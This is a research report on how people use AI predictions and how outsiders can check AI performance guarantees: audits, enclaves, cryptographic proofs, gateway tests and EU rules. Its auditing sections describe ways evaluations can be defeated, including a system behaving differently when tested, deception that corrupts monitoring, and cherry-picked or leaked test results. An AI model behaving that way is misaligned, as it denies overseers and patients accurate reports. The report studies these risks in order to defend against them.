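Ventura and colleagues tested warnings on 418 people in the UK, who each judged an AI system's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction. Before the task, one group saw no examples, and three others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both, plus a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot.

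The warning had small, inconsistent effects. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's actual performance. The group with the warning differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no noticeable difference.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. Which of five sets of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the AI's actual performance, and the introduction explained another 3%. This probably exaggerates the role of experience, because the AI performed better on some sets than on others. The gap would have varied by set even if everyone had rated their trust at 70%. In the raw trust ratings, the set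 explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%.

People's judgments also didn't improve over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising because they never learned the correct diagnoses. Radiologists using the scan model have a similar problem, since they may not learn of a missed bleed until weeks later. The experiment measured ratings rather than decisions, so it can't show whether the warning would have changed what anyone did about a mole.

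A system can withhold unreliable predictions instead of warning people about them. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who had to diagnose and treat hospital patients. Inaccurate predictions made the clinicians' decisions less accurate, and withholding unreliable predictions reduced this effect.

### Explanations and probabilities

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several kinds of support in three experiments. In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles, with an on-screen notice that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. If the 76% held for these puzzles, always following the AI would have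 been much more accurate.

In the second experiment, 100 people were split into five groups of 20, and each person solved ten puzzles. The group without AI got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw answers from an AI that was right on six of the ten puzzles, either alone or with a written explanation, a heat map or probabilities. These groups got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and the differences between them weren't significant. People who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for people who saw written explanations. This difference could be due to chance because the groups were so small, and the two groups also used different AI models.

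The third experiment gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Here explanations written by a language model worked best:

| What participants saw | Correct answers | AI errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| The answer and its probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| The answer and a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

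Only the group given the language model's explanations beat the AI's own 60%, but it still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. Explanations may have helped more here because people can check a verbal argument against the question. A radiologist can also check a bleed that the scan model has outlined, but has no outline to check when the model doesn't flag the scan.

*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) found that people checking legal claims against contracts worked faster with AI predictions, with or without explanations, only when their performance suffered.

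### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Other experiments gave people prediction sets, which come with a statistical guarantee. A prediction set is a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a stated average probability, called its coverage. The list is computed from a calibration sample, much as in conformal risk control, and gets longer when the model is less certain.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a randomized trial with 450 people, 50 in each group. They identified objects in photographs shown for a fifth of a second, emotions in Reddit comments, or the type of thing a highlighted name referred to. Some had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw a prediction set with the same coverage as the top three. Prediction sets raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations of people's scores compared with no help,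 a large effect, and by 0.4 to 0.7 compared with the top three answers.

Much of the benefit seems to come from keeping the sets short. People were most accurate when the set contained a single answer. In a follow-up on the Reddit comments, the researchers made the sets slightly longer, with 2.77 labels on average instead of 2.49, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People shown the model's top three answers had scored 55.4%. The model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people using the sets were still less accurate than the model alone.

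Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested much longer lists. They asked 600 Americans to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Each of four groups of 150 saw either no predictions, the model's top answer, its top ten, or a prediction set with 95% coverage. On ordinary images that were hard for the model, people with prediction sets labeled 74.2% correctly when the sets averaged eight labels and 52.8% when they averaged about 51.

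Twelve of each person's 16 images had heavy blur, snow or frost added, so the guarantee no longer applied to them. On the easy ones, people with prediction sets did worst of the three groups with AI, at 79.5% compared with 89.6% for those with the top answer. The hard ones gave mixed results:

| Hard altered images | No AI | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets averaging 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
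| Sets averaging 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Sets averaging 30 labels helped, but people did no better with sets averaging 91 labels than with no AI. In both rows, people did worse with only the top answer than with no AI.

Even the benefit in the first row may be overstated. The sets for these hard images contained the right label 90% of the time, but across all images with the same five kinds of alteration, coverage ranged from 72% to 91%. A hospital that buys an unfamiliar scanner could therefore get lower coverage than Zhang and colleagues' participants did.

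Long lists may also contain answers that an expert would rule out. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for cervical cells with labels from several experts. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

### Equal guarantees and unequal benefits

Guaranteeing the same coverage for every group can make the benefits of prediction sets less equal. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran trials with 600 people on three tasks: identifying occupations from photographs, identifying them from biographies, and recognizing emotions in voices. For each task, they compared no help with three kinds of prediction set, including one with 90% coverage overall and one with 90% coverage in each age or gender group.

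On all three tasks, equal coverage made the benefits more unequal than overall coverage did. In the photographs, sets with overall coverage raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for younger people and 8% for older people. Sets with equal coverage raised the odds by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people, although the decrease wasn't statistically significant. Some groups were harder for the model, so they needed larger sets to reach 90% coverage, and larger sets are less useful.

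Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing the length of the lists instead. That may be reasonable when someone must choose a single label, but it would be risky for urgent scans because it could allow more misses in groups that are harder to classify. The hospital should keep its miss limit for each group and report false alarms the same way. If patients over 80 get many more false alarms, radiologists may start to discount flags for these patients, whose care could then be worse even though the model's miss rate is the same for every group.

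### Do people understand what is guaranteed?

None of these trials directly tested whether people understood the guarantee. In the 2024 trial with short lists, people chose an answer from the prediction set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. These overall rates don't show whether people rejected the set when there was good reason to think it wrong, as someone who understands coverage would, so the close match may not mean they understood the guarantee. On the Reddit comments, people chose a wrong answer from the set at least a third of the time.

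Zhang and colleagues leave open whether users misread coverage as they do confidence intervals, for example by ruling out every label that isn't in the set. For the scan model, the equivalent mistake would be to treat an unflagged scan as clear. The commentary *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) points out that the guarantee applies to the method, while people generally want to know about the case in front of them. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) describes another possible misconception, that conformal prediction is robust to distribution shift.

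*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better wording alone won't fix the problem, because the relationship between coverage and a decision maker's goals is unclear. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment didn't seem to value the guarantee. On average, they would have paid $1.78 to keep the prediction sets, about the same as for the top answer ($1.70) or the top ten ($1.84). The University of California, San Francisco has registered a randomized study of whether showing clinicians an AI system's uncertainty improves their diagnoses.

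### Frequencies, severity and ranges

Medicine has older evidence on how to word a risk. Natural frequencies describe a risk by counting people or cases. For example, if 45 of every 1,000 body scans show an abscess, the tool in the 2026 FDA file would flag 43 of them and 41 of the other 955, so about half its flags would be right. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 German doctors to work out how likely a positive test result was to be right. The doctors answered correctly in 10% of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies. None of the AI experiments above compared the two formats.

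Words such as "rare" are a poor substitute for numbers, especially for severe harms. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) asked patients taking statins how likely they were to get two side effects. Patients who read that pancreatitis was "rare" put their chance of getting it at 18% on average, compared with 2% for those who read a number. For constipation, described as "common", the averages were 34% and 8%.

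The AI experiments provide little evidence about severity because they mostly counted all wrong answers equally. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each answer was from the right one in a tree of categories, so confusing two breeds of dog counted as a smaller error than confusing a dog with a truck. For hard, ordinary images with short prediction sets, participants' answers were on average 1.5 steps from the right one when they saw the sets, 1.8 when they saw the AI's top answer, and 2.4 without AI. Advice can therefore make errors milder as well as less frequent, but the errors in this experiment had no serious consequences.

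Experiments in areas other than AI advice suggest that vendors who worry about looking unreliable may lose little trust by giving a range. In experiments on public statistics, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that stating uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) found that adding uncertainty estimates to weather forecasts improved people's decisions.

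### Model cards and labels

Vendors already have several formats for performance claims. Model cards are short documents about a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Medical devices come with instructions for use, some health-AI groups promote labels modelled on food labels, and auditors can publish summaries of their findings.

There is very little evidence that buyers or clinicians read any of these documents. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) added detailed cards to 42 popular models on a public model-sharing site, and downloads rose moderately. This suggests that some developers notice cards, but it doesn't show that they understood the limitations or that a hospital buyer would read the cards. Even a careful reader may not find the figure they need, as with Claude 2's model card.

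Ventura and colleagues' introduction, which participants had to go through before starting, is the closest thing to a test of a label, and its effects were small. A label that busy radiologists can skip will probably have even smaller effects, so the most important limits should appear in the software they use to read scans.

### The scan guarantee for three readers

The full guarantee has six elements, and few people need all of them at once. The versions below use invented test results, with 11 misses in 400 urgent scans and false alarms on 5% of the scans that weren't urgent. The radiologist's version would appear beside the queue:

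> This software sorts the queue but does not clear scans. About 45 of every 1,000 emergency head scans are urgent, and the software should leave no more than about two of those unflagged. It also flags about 48 that are not urgent. Ten of its 11 misses in testing were small, shallow bleeds. The number beside each unflagged scan shows how many of 100 similar scans were urgent. If a scan is outside the tested conditions, the software shows no result.

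The first two sentences are meant to stop radiologists from treating an unflagged scan as clear. The counts follow Hoffrage and Gigerenzer. Each scan has a number beside it because Behzad and colleagues found that case-by-case figures help, although a misleadingly low number could make a miss more likely. The software withholds results outside the tested conditions because participants in Zhang and colleagues' study did worse with poor predictions than with no help, and because withholding such predictions protected clinicians in the 2025 study. The confidence level is omitted because a radiologist can't act on it while reading a scan.

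A hospital buyer has more time and needs to compare products:

> Version 3.2 of the software, at its factory threshold, missed 11 of 400 urgent scans of adults at the listed hospitals and on the listed scanners. An independent panel decided which scans were urgent. For 500 urgent scans a year, this result is consistent with an average of 7 to 24 misses, and the guaranteed limit of 5% would be 25. The software missed 10 of 150 small, shallow bleeds and 1 of 250 other urgent findings, so the 5% limit does not apply to small bleeds on their own. The software is expected to raise about 525 false alarms a year, affecting 5% of non-urgent scans overall and 9% for patients over 80. The method used to set the limit produces a correct limit at least 95% of the time. The guarantee ends after twelve months, or sooner if the model, threshold or scanners change.

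The range is included because van der Bles and colleagues' results suggest that it will reduce trust only slightly. The false-alarm rate for patients over 80 is included because Cresswell and colleagues found that equal guarantees can bring unequal benefits. Separate counts for small bleeds let the buyer judge how serious they are, which none of these experiments can determine.

The patient's version is the shortest:

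> A radiologist will read your scan. Software helps decide which scans to read first. Of every 100 people with an urgent problem, it overlooks between 1 and 5, and their scans wait in the normal queue. These numbers describe patients as a group, so your own chance may be higher or lower. If you feel worse while you wait, tell a nurse straight away.

It uses numbers where a leaflet might say "rarely" because of what Knapp and colleagues found. It includes the sentence about groups because the guarantee is about the method, not one person. The last sentence gives the patient something to do, which the percentage alone does not.

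Nobody has tested these three texts. A hospital could give radiologists either the original guarantee or the new version and ask what they would do with an unflagged scan from a patient with a severe headache. If the new wording raised the share of safe answers from 60% to 80%, the hospital would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the improvement, four times as many as Cohen and colleagues had.

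## How outsiders can check a guarantee

The hospital can't tell whether the vendor's scan guarantee is true just by reading it. A sceptical buyer would want to know whether the vendor ran the test as described, the test scans resemble the hospital's own, the software now in use is the version that passed, and whoever ran the test was free to report a failure. No single check establishes all of this. Some checks require a lot of trust in the people involved, while others rely mainly on hardware or mathematics.

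### Repeating a published test

Outsiders can check a guarantee most easily if the vendor publishes its protocol so that they can repeat the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends recording the procedures, evidence and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to verify the result. It also recommends pre-registration, in which the auditor sets the questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results.

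Without pre-registration, a vendor can test many versions and publish only the best result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one leading AI company tried 27 private variants on a public chatbot ranking and then published the top scorer. Suppose the scan vendor had 27 versions that each miss exactly 5% of urgent scans, and tested each on a fresh sample of 59 urgent scans. Any one version has slightly less than a 5% chance of missing none, but the chance that at least one of the 27 misses none is about 74%.

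Publishing the test scans as well would let anyone rerun the test, but developers could then train on them, deliberately or by accident. Trask and colleagues cite strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 language models. They also cite a finding that leaks inflate scores, especially those of larger models.

### Secret test sets

A third party can easily keep its test cases secret if it can run the system on its own computers. For example, a hospital with the scan model on its own server can feed it confidential scans and count the misses.

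Many commercial models run only on machines that the developer controls, so the developer receives every test question. Contracts and promises not to keep logs help, but the tester has to trust the developer to honour them. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the test include canary data, which is distinctive material that can later reveal whether a model was trained on it.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the test cases are any good. At a minimum, the third party should publish where the scans came from, how it chose them, who labelled them and how many show each kind of bleed.

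### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors with inside access can also check whether a company follows its own safety rules. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors published in January 2026, describes what auditors could conclude, and what they could still miss, at each of its four AI Assurance Levels. The cost estimates are very rough:

| Level | Access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors can still miss | Cost |
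|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions, a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Some model internals, extensive documents, staff interviews | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rule | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden systems, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
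| 3, high | All models and records, for several years | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

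The proposal recommends level 1 for all companies that build the most capable models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. Auditors could already reach level 1 in January 2026, and the proposal forecast that level 2 would be ready by the middle of that year. According to the proposal, levels 3 and 4 might be possible in early and late 2027, respectively, if companies and funders soon invested heavily.

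The top two levels are hard to reach mainly because auditors would have to know that the company had left out nothing important. An employee could switch off a safety feature or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an auditor examining a single system might never find out. To rule out secret training, auditors would need to account for the company's computing power, which is technically difficult. They would also have to monitor the company continuously, since a small change can invalidate an earlier finding. The company often has good reason to protect the records they need, such as its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

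Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the others. For example, the scan vendor might run an excellent version in the cloud and leave an older one on hospital servers, and those hospitals would learn little from an audit of the cloud version.

### Attestation by secure hardware

With secure hardware, an auditor can test a secret model on secret cases. The test runs in an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol that would work like this for the scan model:

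1. The enclave starts, and the chip calculates a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the software inside. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that only it holds.
2. The vendor and the auditor each check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they agreed to use.
3. The vendor sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted scans, the right answers and the scoring program.
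4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the score. It also signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes this in a public log.
5. In daily use, a new enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log, and signs each result it sends to the hospital.

The protocol therefore covers both the test and the version in use. Most other checks cover only one of these.

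Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The enclave caused little of the slowdown, since the same number of processor cores produced only 2.04 tokens per second without one. The model also had to be compressed to fit in memory, and it scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. A vendor that audits a compressed copy shouldn't state the result as a guarantee for the full model.

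Newer GPUs support enclaves directly, with a much smaller slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. The largest model they tested had 397 billion parameters. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of technology, and they didn't test whether the protection holds. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that throughput on an older chip fell by 11.5% to 20.2% under load.

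*Frontier AI Auditing* noted in January that pilots of mutually secret testing had used only small, non-production models. By November, Trask and colleagues had tested a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave on a single GPU. The prompts came from the secret reserve of a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers.

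This pilot is good evidence that the method is practical for commercial models, but it still required a lot of trust in Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them. In this case, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that signed and verified the attestation. AVERI also couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, so it couldn't confirm from the code alone that no prompts could leak. It knowingly accepted this arrangement. Many of the paper's authors work at Google.

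The scan vendor would have a precedent for using an enclave. Trask and colleagues point out that MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, has already evaluated encrypted imaging models in one.

Enclaves can also have security flaws. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that users can choose which manufacturer to trust, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the model or the test.

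### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. It lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about the data. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "verifiable testing" for a proof that a reported score comes from a particular model and a declared test set. For the scan model, the steps would be roughly these:

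1. The vendor publishes a commitment to the model, which is a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The vendor and the hospital agree on the test scans and the right answers.
3. The vendor runs the model on every scan, keeps a record of the intermediate calculations and commits to that record too.
4. The vendor answers random mathematical challenges about the record. A hash of the commitments determines the challenges, so the vendor can't choose easy ones.
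5. The vendor adds a proof that it counted the misses correctly. Anyone can then check the whole proof without seeing the weights.

Proving each answer is the expensive part, and recent demonstrations have concentrated on it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves complete replies from language models with about 32 billion parameters. The proof for 4,096 tokens takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

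FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, keeps the weights secret and works on a much larger model. *Maverick* (2026) puts the time to check a FlashProve proof at about 21 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took over six minutes on a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper proposes a much faster check that rests on weaker assumptions.

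| System | Model | Time to produce a proof | Keeps weights secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | 58.8 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

FlashProve is faster when it processes prompts together. Solberg reports about 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24, or roughly nine seconds per 1,024-token prompt.

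These costs are affordable for a test, but probably not for every answer a busy service gives. At Sable's price, proofs for the 2,995 clean tests that a 0.1% limit requires would cost about $190. Proofs for the tests that a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires would cost about $190 million.

Sable and FlashProve prove nothing about the model as companies normally run it. A proof needs arithmetic that always gives the same result, but ordinary AI hardware rounds numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Both systems therefore convert the model into a copy that uses only whole numbers. Sable's copy of Qwen2.5 gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. Copies of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. A difference of 1.7 points is too large to ignore when a guarantee has a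 5% limit, so the provider should either serve the copy or test the original separately.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the copy by checking random samples of the calculations that the served model performed. The drawback is a large tolerance. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Reducing the tolerance to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song's main demonstration used a model with 0.6 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves only a sample of the computation and, in one run, handled a model with 70 billion parameters.

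### Whether the test data resemble real use

Neither an enclave nor a proof can establish that the test scans are labeled correctly or that they resemble the hospital's scans. In the invented results for the hospital buyer, the model missed 6.7% of small, shallow bleeds but only one of the 250 other urgent findings. A vendor that tested only those 250 could produce a valid proof of a 0.4% miss rate.

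*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) makes the same point about records in general. It cites a service that kept fingerprints of 3,413 public web addresses. For 74 of them, the download had stopped at exactly the tool's size limit, so those fingerprints were genuine but may have covered only part of each page. The paper proposes that every important record state whether the observation was complete, which population it came from, and what the auditor left out and why. This would help the hospital spot missing small bleeds if the vendor filled in the record honestly.

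The hospital would be safer choosing the scans itself. The vendor would first commit to a version of the model, and the hospital would then draw a random sample of its own recent scans and have independent radiologists label the sample. The vendor could neither pick easy cases nor adjust the model to fit the sample. The result would still describe only recent patients, so the hospital would need to keep monitoring for later changes.

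### Is a gateway serving the promised model?

Many users reach language models through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to models from several companies. A gateway can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model than the one the user paid for. The user sees only text, so hardware attestation and proofs help only if the provider offers them.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, July 2026) presents a test called IRIS that needs only the returned text. The auditor repeatedly asks for random numbers or strings, because language models are bad at producing them and each model fails in its own way. The auditor first collects answers from a trusted source of the promised model and from likely substitutes, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The auditor then fixes the number of queries, sends them to the gateway, and counts the answers that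 would be unusual for the promised model.

The main experiment covered 17 models and all 272 ways of pairing a promised model with a different substitute. Zhang and colleagues mixed real answers from the two models to imitate a dishonest gateway. With 80 queries per audit, the results were:

| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Audits that detected it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
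| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

These rates leave out 54 of the 272 pairs, for which the test returned no verdict because the two models' answers were too similar. Some pairs were closely related models, such as two from the same family. In others, the promised model's answers had no distinctive features. Counting all 272 pairs, the test could detect a 30% share at least 95% of the time for only about half.

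An honest gateway failed the test 1.7% of the time on average, but 56% of the time for one pair. A stricter version of the test cut the average to 0.65% and the worst case to 39%, but it detected a 30% share only 78% of the time, down from 85%. A customer should therefore repeat a failed audit before accusing anyone.

The method for choosing the number of queries in advance was less successful. Zhang and colleagues set it to give a 90% chance of detecting a 30% share. It classified 14 pairs as impossible to test and recommended an average of 112 queries for the rest. Only 17.8% of those remaining pairs reached the 90% target, probably because each calculation used only about 33 calibration answers.

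A difference can also arise without cheating. Zhang and colleagues compared companies that offered the same open model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart, because the companies compress the model differently or run it with different software. Even an innocent difference matters, though, if a performance guarantee covers one particular version.

A system, or the company that provides it, may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. Auditors with inside access can reduce this risk by comparing the tested version with the deployed one. An enclave that signs every answer also reduces the risk. Neither removes it, so auditors should also use test cases that look like ordinary requests and compare the results with real users' outcomes.

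### Grading an auditor's independence

Most of these checks still depend on an auditor who is willing to report bad news. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales, and taking the lowest grade as the overall result:

- **Control:** A company that reviews itself gets 0, an outside auditor that it pays gets 2, and an auditor that someone else appoints and pays gets 3, provided it has enforceable rights of access.
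- **Shared technology:** An AI auditor gets a low grade if it uses the same underlying model or tools as the system it audits.
- **Evidence:** A system's own account of what it did gets 0, logs that the provider controls get 1, and records from an enclave get 3.

Suppose the scan vendor pays an outside laboratory, independent radiologists recheck the results, and the laboratory relies on the vendor's logs. These arrangements get grades of 2, 3 and 1 respectively, so the audit gets 1 overall, the lowest of the three. Replacing the logs with signed records would raise the overall grade to 2. Raising it to 3 would also require someone other than the vendor to pay the laboratory.

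An AI auditor that shares technology with the system it checks may miss the same faults, just as two scan models may miss the same faint bleeds. If the system and the auditor each overlook 10% of faults, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both overlook 5.5% of faults, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. At that correlation, no number of AI auditors is worth more than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

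They also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The figure is illustrative because it depends on assumed values for how often the auditor shares the agent's blind spots and how often an internal team reports what it finds. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a badly designed audit can deliver "well-attested irrelevance", so a high grade does not make an audit useful.

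### Who pays the auditor

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the organisations that assess the most capable AI models get most of their money from philanthropy and from the companies they assess. The assessments are mostly voluntary, so an assessor that publishes harsh findings may lose access to the next model. Paying the same fee whatever the result doesn't solve this, because the auditor may still hope for more work. The paper compares the danger to what happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when some audits gave approval without real scrutiny.

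As standard safeguards, auditors in other industries disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between an audit firm and a client, and avoid depending on one client for more than about 10% or 15% of their fees. The last rule may be hard to follow in AI because so few companies build the most capable models.

A more thorough solution is for someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. The proposal lists insurers, funds run by a regulator, business customers and an industry-wide levy as options. It describes insurers as promising because they lose money if they misjudge a risk, but it doesn't recommend any one model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. It still calls for progress by the end of 2026, and its third assurance level would bar the audited company from paying any of the cost.

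The hospitals that use the scan model could appoint the auditor together and share the cost. They have more reason than the vendor to want an accurate miss rate, although a hospital that has already bought the product may be reluctant to hear that it fails.

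## What laws, standards and insurance contracts promise users

An honest audit helps the hospital only if somebody has to act on a bad result. The hospital's claims against the vendor come from product law and its contract, which promise very different things.

### What the EU AI Act requires of accuracy

The EU's AI Act puts most high-risk systems into two groups. The first covers uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The second covers AI in products that need outside assessment under EU product law, and would normally include the scan model because it is a medical device.

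The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" that stays consistent throughout the system's life. The provider must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Under *Recital 74*, part of the Act's preamble, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. This is a loose standard for head scans, since all three Stockholm products were on the market and two missed more than a third of the bleeds.

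Article 9 comes closest to demanding a guarantee. Before sale, the provider must test the system "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A provider that set a 5% limit on the miss rate before testing would satisfy that wording, but on its face, so would one that set 15% and could argue that 15% was appropriate. The article also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but doesn't say who judges it, and in practice the provider does so first.

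*Article 13* lists what the instructions must contain. The scan vendor would have to state the accuracy that the hospital can expect, any known circumstances that might change it, the changes already planned, and the system's expected lifetime. The vendor would have to report results for particular patient groups only "when appropriate". The article doesn't require a sample size or a confidence level. A vendor whose model missed one of 33 urgent scans in testing could therefore declare that the model catches 97%, although the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 13.6%.

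*Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data after the sale, for as long as the system is in use. Deployers may supply this data. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. The article sets no alarm threshold and no minimum number of confirmed cases. A good template would add a minimum number of confirmed cases, since a monitor without any never raises an alarm.

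The vendor, the hospital and the authorities owe nearly all of these duties to one another. The instructions are for the hospital. A patient can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act's right to an explanation of a decision covers only Annex III uses, and the Act gives nobody a right to compensation.

### Who assesses conformity, and the missing standards

For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system. *Article 43*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, assigns points 2 to 8 of that annex to "internal control". Under *Annex VI*, on the same site, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documents, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match those documents. A hiring tool can therefore reach the market without outside testing. Some biometric systems need a notified body. Medical devices follow the procedure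 in their own product law, so a notified body would normally examine the scan vendor's file.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these general duties into technical detail. If a system conforms to one, the authorities presume that it meets the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard was in place. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management systems. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Such a standard governs how a company organises its work, and a well-organised company can still sell a model that misses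 a third of bleeds.

The accuracy standard is much further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives the project's start date as 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* reproduces the standard's scope, which is "not specific to any particular sector", so the standard is unlikely to contain a miss rate for head scans. The risk-management standard is further along. CEN's members received the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), for comment in May.

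In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the Commission asks for an accuracy standard that requires providers to choose, declare, measure and validate their metrics in view of the risks to health, safety and rights. Where justified, the standard should also include metrics and "suitably defined levels" for particular kinds of system. The committees writing the standard could therefore set a numerical limit for scan software, but they don't have to. Their choices matter a good deal to people outside the committees. On 27 November 2026, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission to make the process more transparent.

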